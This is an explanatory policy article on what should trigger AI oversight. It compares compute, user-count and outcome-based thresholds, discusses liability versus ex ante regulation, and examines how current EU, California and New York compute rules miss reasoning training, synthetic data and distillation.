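# What should trigger AI oversight: observed outcomes or design features and inputs?

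## What is a regulatory trigger, and what can it be tied to?

A regulatory trigger is a fact that, once established, brings a legal duty into force. Most regulation has one. The law first settles whom it covers, then what they must do. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and American businesses that take in less than $500,000 a year are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties.

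Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) also need triggers, and lawmakers and companies have chosen very different ones. The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Discrimination law can apply because of results, such as a gap between the rates at which an employer hires men and women. The leading AI companies have written safety policies whose requirements depend on what a model does in tests. Some of these facts are available before anyone uses the system, and others only afterward. Early triggers leave time to prevent harm but depend on a guess about what the system will do, whereas late triggers rely on evidence that includes harm people have already suffered.

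### Triggers, thresholds and duties

A threshold is a numerical trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a simple decision rule that gives entities above a set value of some quantity more scrutiny than the rest. California's governor requested the report to guide state policy on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The report's example is a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Many triggers are not numerical, such as "the maker sells this product for use in hiring."

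The duty is what the company must do once the trigger is met. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues at length about which developers a law should cover but deliberately leaves open what the law should require of them, since the same trigger can lead to light or heavy requirements. The trigger and the duty can also concern different things. A statute could apply because of a fact about one model but impose duties on the whole company, including some that have little to do with that model, such as watching for sabotage by insiders.

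Complying with one duty can also reveal facts that trigger another. Suppose a developer's compute count passes a threshold, so the law requires it to test the model. The tests show that the model is good at breaking into computer networks, and that result triggers a duty to protect the model against theft. The compute count here is only a reason to test the model, not evidence that it is dangerous. So the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger is stronger against a law that bans models above a threshold than against one that requires tests.

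In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss thresholds that would require a company to undergo an outside audit. They distinguish two errors: burdensome audits of companies that pose little risk, and weak or absent audits of companies that pose a lot. People disagree about which error is more tolerable, and the answer probably depends largely on the duty the threshold triggers. Wrongly requiring a short disclosure from a small firm would be a small burden, whereas wrongly requiring a full audit might stop it from launching a product.

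### Two meanings of "input"

In arguments about frontier AI, an input is a resource that a developer uses to build a model, such as computation, data or money. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, lists training compute, dataset size and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) as technical inputs and characteristics. "Input" has a different meaning in arguments about discrimination, where it refers to information about a person that a model uses to reach a decision, such as income or postcode.

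"Regulate the inputs" could refer to resource inputs or input variables, which have almost nothing to do with each other. Rules about resource inputs concern how powerful a system might be, while rules about input variables concern the grounds on which it treats people differently. A bank's loan model may need very little computation to train and still use an applicant's postcode, while a chatbot may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and have no fixed list of variables.

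Training data counts as a resource, even when its type matters more than its amount. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models, but a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### From planning to use

Resource inputs and input variables are both ex ante properties, meaning facts about a system or its maker that can be known before the system goes into use. Observed outcomes are effects measured once the system is in use. Several years may pass between the earliest and the latest of these facts.

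| When someone can first know it | Trigger | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project starts | Company size or yearly spending | Ex ante property |
| Planning | Expected training compute; input variables | Ex ante property |
| Between planning and sale | Intended purpose | Ex ante property |
| End of the first stage of training | Pretraining loss | Ex ante property |
| Model finished, usually before release | Evaluation results | In between |
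| Some months into use | Number of users | Observed in use, though not a harm |
| After enough decisions to compare groups | Disparities | Observed outcome |
| After something goes wrong | Incidents | Observed outcome |

Company size can be known earliest because it does not depend on any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Developers also estimate training compute in advance, if only to budget for it. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, is not known until the first stage of training ends. The timing varies for intended purpose, which is the use a maker states for its product. The maker of a tool for screening job applications knows the purpose from the start, but the maker of a general-purpose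 model may learn it later from customers.

Bommasani and colleagues call the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable its determination time, and argue that a duty cannot easily apply to anything done before then. If a developer learns only after release that it has crossed a threshold, it is too late to require it to handle its training data more carefully. Knowing earlier also gives companies time to prepare.

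Determination time differs from lag, which is the time between a danger arising and the trigger firing. A compute trigger can fire before there is any danger, in which case there is no lag. An incident trigger may fire on the day of an accident, but the flaw that caused it could have been in the product for years.

Evaluation results, which record what a model does in a test, fall between inputs and outcomes. Like outcomes, they require someone to observe the system, so a developer cannot work them out from a budget. *Legal Considerations* points out that capabilities are generally not measurable until training is over, which makes them awkward triggers for rules about development itself. But the test takes place in a laboratory, usually before the public has the model, so a regulator can still attach duties to its release. The test cannot show how people will really use the model, or on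 whom. Duties attached to release may also come too late to prevent some harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to identify, and a developer may use a model internally before any outsider sees it.

### The California Report's families and tests

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds for AI developers into four families, and give each a counterpart from another field of law.

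- Developer-level thresholds use facts about the company, such as head count. American workplace-safety rules partly exempt firms with at most ten employees from keeping logs of injuries.
- Cost-level thresholds use what a model takes to build, in computation or money. The counterpart here is the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. (The analogy is loose, as emissions are not something a plant spends.)
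- Model-level thresholds use properties of the finished model, for instance its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. American law similarly relies on laboratory tests to limit lead in children's products to 100 parts per million.
- Impact-level thresholds use the model's footprint in the world, such as how many businesses rely on it. The EU's Digital Services Act, with its line at 45 million users, is the precedent.

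The scheme was clearly designed for developers of general-purpose models. Disparities and incidents would presumably count as impact, although the report covers incidents in a separate chapter, as events to report and learn from. Intended purpose and input variables don't clearly fit any of the scheme's categories. The closest match is a remark that impact depends on the type of use, such as hiring, housing or criminal justice, as well as the amount.

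The default advice is to match the threshold to the aim. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt companies below a certain head count or revenue. If it fears misuse of a dangerous skill, it can use test results for that skill, and if it fears large-scale disruption, it can use impact. The report also highlights three practical considerations: determination time, measurability and external verifiability.

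Measurability covers both how hard a quantity is to measure and whether people agree on a method. It tends to get worse as a trigger gets closer to what lawmakers care about. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are a proxy for risk. Compute is fairly easy to count, capabilities are much harder to measure, and risk is harder still.

A trigger is externally verifiable if people outside the regulated company can check whether the company meets it. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a test, but they may need to monitor the machines to check training compute, and they may have no way to see the size of a training dataset. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York law on hiring software that let each employer decide whether it was covered. This led to widespread null compliance, in which an employer published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether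 it was breaking the law or fell outside it.

These criteria should also include resistance to gaming. Gaming means changing the measured quantity, or how a company reports it, without reducing the risk that the quantity stands for. A trigger can be early, measurable and open to inspection, yet still be gamed if a company can easily stay just below the threshold. *Legal Considerations* cites Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, but still counts difficulty of manipulation among the strengths of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident, because many questions about what to include in the count have several defensible answers. They see a worse problem with triggers that refer directly to dangerous properties, because a developer that comes under the law only if it finds such a property has a reason not to look. This is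 a serious objection to using evaluation results as the sole trigger, but it is much weaker where some other fact, such as spending, has already obliged the company to run the tests.

The California Report advises against generic developer-level thresholds, because small companies can build influential models (its example is DeepSeek, in China) while large companies in other industries may only be trying AI out. It says training compute should not be used alone and works best, if at all, as an easy first filter. It calls test results and real-world impact "promising" because they are closest to the harms. However, there is no agreement yet on which tests to trust, and developers who publish their models openly may not know who uses them. Whichever metric regulators choose, the report recommends having a way to replace it as well as update the threshold.

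### An example: 45 million users

The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines rather than AI, already uses an impact threshold. Its strictest duties, including risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers, apply to services that average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The legal text, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, provides for adjusting the number if the population changes by 5% or more.

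Determination comes late by design, since a service needs users before anyone can count them, and the count is a six-month average. For example, the search function of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had about 41.3 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. In October 2025, Euronews (2025) reported OpenAI's next figure, 120.4 million. By April 2026 it was around 159 million, and the European Commission was still assessing the matter, as Brandstätter (2026) wrote in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, more than ten months after the publication of a figure well over twice the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according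 to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

Counting users is complicated. The European Commission's non-binding *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains that a platform must count sellers, advertisers and everyone who sees its content, whether or not they register or buy anything. Platforms should avoid counting the same person twice where possible, but the law does not authorise them to track people for this purpose. They may choose to leave out bots if they can identify them, so two services with identical traffic could properly publish different totals.

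The online fashion shop Zalando took the question to court. It sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it a platform under the law. Zalando put the relevant audience at around 30 million, well below the threshold, based on the value of those sellers' sales. The Commission counted the whole site's audience of 83 million, which is well above it. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission could assume that all of them had. RTÉ reported that the company would appeal.

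Outsiders can check these figures better than one might expect, given that companies calculate them themselves. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, regulators can demand explanations and evidence for the figures, and the Commission can also draw on other data. Platforms below the threshold, apart from the smallest firms, have to publish their numbers too, so a missing figure is usually a visible breach, whereas New York's employers faced no such check.

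A platform that games the threshold by driving away real users to stay under 45 million has still reduced its reach, which is what the rule is about. The definition of who counts as a user is easier to game. The Zalando judgment discourages convenient estimates by making the company bear the consequences of its own poor measurement. It may also encourage companies to redesign their pages to separate visitors who count from those who do not.

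ChatGPT raises the same issue without any suggestion of trickery. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that only a fraction of ChatGPT's EU users use its search function, and that ordinary chats do not necessarily search the web. The trigger does not cover those chats, but the duties might, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one of them.

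## When is it better to act before harm than after it?

Economists studied the trade-off between early and late triggers long before AI became a concern, mostly for accidents. They compared two ways of getting people to take care. Under safety regulation, the state sets requirements in advance and enforces them whether or not anything goes wrong. Under liability, the state sets no requirements in advance, but people who cause harm may have to pay their victims, so the trigger is an observed outcome.

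Liability can still prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them and may know better than any official how to do so. This works only when the expectation is strong enough to change how the company acts.

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the classic comparison of liability and regulation, identifies four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

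People who create a risk often know more about it than a regulator does, which favours liability. A homeowner cutting down a tree, for example, knows far more than a regulator about whether it will hit the neighbour's garage. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), assumes that a regulator cannot tell one party's circumstances from another's, so the regulator has to set a single standard that is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous. But a regulator may be better informed about risks that take specialist knowledge to assess, such as those of a chemical that causes cancer. Regulation does particularly well in the model when companies badly underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

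Ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a company with $1 million in assets might cause $100 million of damage, the threat of a lawsuit deters it no more than if the damage were $1 million. Shavell's examples of harm on this scale include collapsing dams and nuclear accidents.

The threat is also weak if victims are unlikely to sue. They may be unable to trace an illness to its source, or each may have lost too little to make a case worthwhile. Some harms from AI are probably like this. For example, a job applicant rejected by hiring software may never learn that software was involved.

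A liability case costs nothing until harm occurs, whereas regulators have to spend money checking the careful as well as the careless. But lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

These factors conflict for AI. A developer generally knows more about its own model than a regulator does, which favours liability. But a small developer could release a model that does far more damage than the developer could pay for, which favours acting before harm occurs.

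The companion paper compares liability and regulation in a model where a company spends *x* on precautions and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If an accident would do harm *h*, the best level of spending for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. Under liability, the company instead minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of its assets. It spends too little unless a lawsuit is certain and it can pay in full. A regulator who knows only the average harm, *E(h)*, chooses one standard *s* for all companies by minimising *s + p(s)E(h)*.

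In Shavell's example, an accident would cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm depending on the company, with every thousand-dollar amount equally common. The best uniform standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on precautions. Whether this standard does better than liability depends on the companies' assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best required spending if companies are also liable |
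|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, the best policy combines liability with a standard below $86.12. The regulator can set a lower standard because fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. With a $70 standard, only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm spend more because of the rule. In the bottom row, liability adds nothing because the threat of lawsuits is too weak to make any company exceed the standard.

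### When nobody knows what a court will decide

Shavell's case for using both liability and regulation depends on companies escaping some of their liability. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson find another reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), which applies even if every victim sues and every company can pay. Under the usual negligence rule, a company owes damages only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. But the company has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will require.

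A company that is unsure how much care a court will require may take too much or too little. If it has a fairly good idea of the standard, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing in court, so it may take more precautions than it should. If it has very little idea, extra care barely changes the odds, and it may escape paying even if it was careless, so it tends to take too little care. Kolstad and colleagues' 1987 working paper gives car accidents as an example of a well-understood risk and genetic engineering, then a new technology, as a poorly understood one. AI currently looks more like genetic engineering did then.

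A compulsory minimum makes companies take more care, which helps if they are taking too little and makes matters worse if they are already taking too much. Even where it helps, the minimum should normally be below the ideal level of care, because liability prompts some of the remaining care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, call the argument about uncertainty a conjecture and fill a gap in it.

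The working paper suggests relying on regulation alone when a lawsuit has no chance of succeeding. This might be because the harm is new and its consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic, or because many people each lose so little that they don't notice.

### What a delay costs

Both models treat precautions as a single decision made before any accident, so neither includes a delay between harm and oversight. That delay may matter more than any other factor if oversight begins only when someone notices harm.

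Suppose 100 AI systems go into use on the same day. Ten are hazardous, and each does $2 million of harm a month. Scrutiny costs $1 million per system and stops the harm. Over 12 months, doing nothing would cost $240 million, while scrutinising every system at the start would cost $100 million.

An ex ante trigger, such as a list of risky uses, catches eight of the ten hazardous systems and flags 20 harmless ones. Scrutinizing these 28 systems costs $28 million, and the two hazardous systems it misses do $48 million of harm over the year, for a total of $76 million.

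An outcome trigger flags all ten hazardous systems and no harmless ones, but only after *L* months. Scrutiny costs $10 million and each month of harm costs $20 million, so the total in millions of dollars is 10 + 20*L*. This is less than 76 if *L* is under 3.3 months. If the trigger takes six months to fire, the total is $130 million, which is worse than scrutinising everything.

Missing a hazardous system costs $24 million over the year, and a false alarm costs $1 million, so scrutiny is worthwhile for any system with more than about a 4% chance of being hazardous. The ex ante trigger does not flag 72 systems, of which two, or just under 3%, are hazardous. The regulator is therefore right not to scrutinise all 72.

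The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table below, costs are in millions of dollars, and *L* is the number of months the outcome trigger would take if people reported all the harm.

| Assumption | Ex ante trigger | Outcome trigger | Outcome trigger is cheaper if *L* is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 76 | 10 + 20*L* | 3.3 months |
| Half of each system's harm goes unreported | 76 | 10 + 40*L* | 1.7 months |
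| Nobody reports five of the ten hazardous systems | 76 | 125 + 10*L* | Never |
| One system causes a single $1 billion loss | 271 | 1,010 + 18*L* | Never |
| Scrutiny costs $3 million per system | 132 | 30 + 20*L* | 5.1 months |
| Only one system is hazardous, and the ex ante trigger catches it | 21 | 1 + 2*L* | 10 months |
| The ex ante trigger is no better than chance | 201 | 10 + 20*L* | 9.5 months |

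The example leaves out deterrence. If companies had to pay for the harm, some would fix their systems before anything went wrong, and Shavell's factors would influence how many. An outcome trigger that only starts an inspection gives companies much less reason to make those fixes early.

### Unreported and irreversible harm

If half the harm goes unreported, the effect on an outcome trigger depends on how the unreported harm is spread across systems. If victims report half of the harm each hazardous system causes, and the regulator acts once reports reach a certain total, the trigger takes twice as long to fire but still catches every system. If victims instead report all the harm from five of the systems and none from the other five, the unreported five continue all year and cause $120 million of harm. The outcome trigger is then worse than acting before harm, even if it fires instantly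 for the five that are reported.

The second situation is also harder to recognise. With a one-month lag, the regulator would record $5 million of scrutiny and $10 million of harm, so the trigger would appear to work very well even though the true total would be $135 million.

Shavell notes that if victims sue in only half of cases, courts can restore the incentive to take care by doubling the damages, although this works only for companies that can afford the larger sum. Triggers for scrutiny have no equivalent remedy, because inspecting the known systems twice as thoroughly still leaves the unknown ones uninspected.

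In the $1 billion case, one of the ten hazardous systems does no monthly harm but will cause a single enormous loss at some point during the year. An outcome trigger cannot fire before that loss unless there is a warning sign, such as a near miss. The ex ante trigger does better, but it still has a one-in-five chance of missing that system. The cheapest policy is now to scrutinise all 100 systems, which costs $100 million.

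This conclusion assumes that the loss is certain unless someone intervenes. If its probability is only one in 100, it adds an average of $10 million to the cost of doing nothing, less than an ordinary hazardous system does. Universal scrutiny becomes cheaper than the ex ante trigger only when the loss multiplied by its probability exceeds $144 million. Anyone who argues for scrutinising every system because of a possible catastrophe therefore needs to estimate how likely it is, and for new technologies that estimate may be little better than a guess.

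Averages are also a poor guide to harm that money cannot repair. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that when damages only partly compensate the victim, as with death or serious injury, the best policy may combine safety rules with liability. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written about high-hazard industries, adds that firms may underestimate their potential losses because they do not believe an accident will happen. It warns that relying only on penalties after the event may be unacceptable when the harm could be catastrophic.

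### The case for waiting

Even in the original example, 20 of the 28 systems that the ex ante trigger flags are harmless. Their makers pay for scrutiny that prevents no harm, and the $1 million figure leaves out any benefits that the public loses while a useful product is on hold. If scrutiny cost $3 million per system, an outcome trigger could fire almost two months later before it became the worse choice. Waiting looks better still if hazardous systems are rare. With one instead of ten, the ex ante trigger's false alarms cost $20 million, and it prevents at most $24 million of harm.

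The early trigger in the example is also quite accurate, and regulators writing rules for a new technology cannot assume theirs will be. If it were no better than picking 28 systems at random, it would catch about three of the hazardous ones and miss seven. Waiting more than nine months for evidence would then be cheaper. An outcome trigger avoids this mistake because it does not require predicting which systems are dangerous. Likewise, Shavell points out that under strict liability, where injurers pay however careful they were, a court needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care would have been worthwhile.

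The argument for waiting until harm occurs is strongest when harms are small, quick to appear and easy to trace, and the company can pay for them. Waiting also lets regulators check their guesses against early evidence, although that evidence can be misleading, especially if some victims are much more likely to complain than others.

### What an early rule can require

Regulators who act early also have to decide what companies must do, and a poor choice can fix attention on the wrong measure. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of rule:

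- Rules on means, which they call technology-based, specify equipment or steps, such as a particular type of valve.
- Performance rules specify a result, such as a limit on emissions, and let the company decide how to achieve it.
- Management rules require the company to study its own risks, make a plan and follow it.

These types of rule differ in the duty they impose, so any of them can follow from an early or a late trigger. Rules on means, which prescribe a method, are easy to check, but companies may be stuck with that method after a better one becomes available. Performance rules, which require a result, are closer to what regulators care about and leave room for invention, provided that someone can measure the result. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* gives the example of emissions limits that would need continuous monitoring of hundreds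 of thousands of smokestacks and pipes. Companies may also game the required number, which The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* attributes to poor monitoring of how they reach it. For AI, a required score on a safety test would be a performance rule, with the same weakness if the test is badly chosen.

Management rules are useful when the regulator does not yet know what to measure. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators developed a rule for plants that use more than a specified amount of a listed dangerous chemical. Each company must analyse what could go wrong at its own plant, develop procedures to reduce the risk and make sure that staff follow them. This duty is flexible, so a plant that turns out to be fairly safe can adopt a plan that reflects its lower risk.

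However, the National Academies point out that regulators may lack the expertise to judge whether the plan is adequate, and that small firms may have to hire or train people to write it.

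## How do training-compute thresholds work, and what do they miss?

The European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which models their frontier AI laws cover. Like any early trigger, a compute threshold depends on a guess about which models will be dangerous.

### Counting the operations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token over and over, and after each batch of predictions the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make them slightly better. A prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustment takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly:

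6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25, FLOP. This is 20% above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 12% of California's threshold of 10^26. The developer could stay under the EU threshold by stopping at 16.6 trillion tokens, and would need about 167 trillion to reach California's.

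The formula uses the number of active parameters, because many recent models contain a large set of sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token takes about as much computation to train as one with 100 billion in total.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. An Nvidia A100 chip, for example, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At 40% of full speed, the model above would occupy 16,000 of these chips for about ten weeks. The two methods use different records, so an auditor can check one against the other.

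Both calculations need to include the compute used after pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about another six. A trillion tokens of attempts would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the example, or about 7%.

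### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish, Article 51 presumes it for any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. When it does, it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its number of users.

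Developers of models in this category must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on counting training compute. Developers can use either the formula or the hardware method, and are expected to make an estimate before the main training run begins. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, so the example model's true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold.

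Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. For the example model, the cut-off would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original took, the cut-off is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Without some such rule, every business that lightly adapted a large model would take on the duties of the company that built it.

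California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law covers any developer that has used, or intends to use, that much compute on a model. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and those with large revenues must also publish a safety framework.

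When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, its definition combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the cost test. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

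There is no federal equivalent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government how they were protecting models above its threshold and how those models performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before most developers had a model above the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | What goes into the count | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
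| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Pretraining, fine-tuning, synthetic data and other work meant to improve the model before release | Applies; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Largely as in California | Takes effect January 2027 |
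| US Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Pretraining and later training, but not synthetic data | Revoked January 2025 |

The American states' threshold is ten times the EU's, and many more companies can afford a training run at the EU's level. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler use, the computing for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26.

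### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest argument for using training compute to trigger oversight, but it is a fairly modest one, and they accept that compute is a "very crude" proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, but fewer errors do not always mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities do not always mean more risk.

They favour compute anyway, because the better proxies are not available when a regulator first decides which models to examine. A law based on compute can require strong security during training, when a thief could already copy the model.

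Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, whereas a test of capabilities may be out of date within a year. It rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Outsiders can also estimate it, because most developers rent at least some of their chips, and the owner of a data centre can see roughly how much computation a customer has used without learning anything about the model's design or data.

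Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to game. If the training method stays the same, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker and presumably less risky model. By contrast, a developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model less capable.

Like the California Report, they conclude that a compute threshold should be a first filter and that test results should determine most of the safeguards. They would let compute alone trigger a few precautions, such as security, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They would not use compute at all for problems such as discrimination in hiring, where how a model is used matters more than its size, or for breaches of copyright and privacy, which small models can also cause.

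If developers whose models cross the threshold must at first only give notice and run some tests, false alarms do little harm. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because then nobody has to run the tests that would reveal the mistake. The most important objections to compute thresholds are therefore about powerful models whose training compute falls below them.

### What the count leaves out

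Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, set out these objections in an article written with policy writers from Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so regulators could get most of the relevant information by counting pretraining compute alone. Since then, developers have found several other ways to improve a model.

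Reasoning training, the form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length, gives much more improvement per operation. In Epoch's comparison of two OpenAI models from 2024, o1 scored 77% on graduate-level science questions and GPT-4o scored 48%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 95% and 50%. Epoch thinks the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. However, OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from giving o1 longer to work on each answer. The evidence is clearer for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

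The EU and California both count the operations used for reasoning training, but they give them the same weight as any others. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could receive another 9 × 10^23 FLOP of reasoning training and become far more capable, but its total of 9.9 × 10^24 would still be just below the EU threshold.

It would be hard to fix this by giving reasoning training a higher weight, because the value of that training depends on how good the model was to begin with and on the quality of the problems and the scoring. Epoch doubts that anyone yet understands these interactions well enough to write a formula. Weights would also remove much of compute's appeal as a measure, since developers and regulators would have to argue about them before they could count anything.

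In 2024, by contrast, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because the research linking compute to performance was about pretraining, later training was usually only about 1% of the total, and developers would otherwise have to recount for every small update. They also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, and wanted regulators to take this into account when setting the threshold and testing the model. The second reason is now weaker. Epoch estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and could soon make up the larger part of the total. That pace could not have lasted long, but a count that excluded reinforcement learning today could miss a large share of training compute.

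Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, text generated by existing models, which raises a different problem because the computation takes place in another model. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch estimates that generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as the pretraining budget. The EU's count includes this compute, but Order 14110 left it out, and California's definition does not mention it. Compute used to sort, filter or grade training data with models is harder to classify, as is compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch says existing rules miss reward models entirely, though the EU's wording, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", could arguably include them.

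Other improvements come after training. A company can give a finished model a web browser, a place to run code and instructions for breaking a long task into steps. Epoch's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can do things the underlying model could not do alone. A user can also pay for more inference, the computation done when a model is used, by letting the model think for longer or make many attempts. No compute threshold in these laws counts inference, and adding it would hardly help, because even small amounts can matter. With the 100-billion-parameter model, a million tokens of thinking take about 2 × 10^17 operations, which is one fifty-millionth of the EU threshold but could be enough to find a serious flaw in a piece of software.

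### A small model with a large teacher

Distillation is the most awkward case for a compute threshold because it can produce a capable model with relatively little compute. A developer first trains a large model, the teacher, and then trains a smaller one, the student, to imitate it. The student learns faster than it would from ordinary text because it trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as well as the token that actually came next. In an early example cited by Epoch, a student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Those were small models from 2019, and nobody should expect the same ratio at the frontier. But distillation is now routine there because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, used a very large model called Behemoth to teach the smaller models in its Llama 4 family.

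Suppose the student has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher has 500 billion active parameters and trained on 40 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Running the teacher to help train the student takes another two operations per active parameter for each token. If the teacher writes a tenth of the student's training text, or 1.5 trillion tokens, this adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it instead rates the alternatives for all 15 trillion tokens, this adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the student's own training.

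| What goes into the count | Total FLOP | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| That, and the teacher writing a tenth of the text | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The student's training, and the teacher rating every token | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| All of the previous row, and the teacher's own training | 1.44 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

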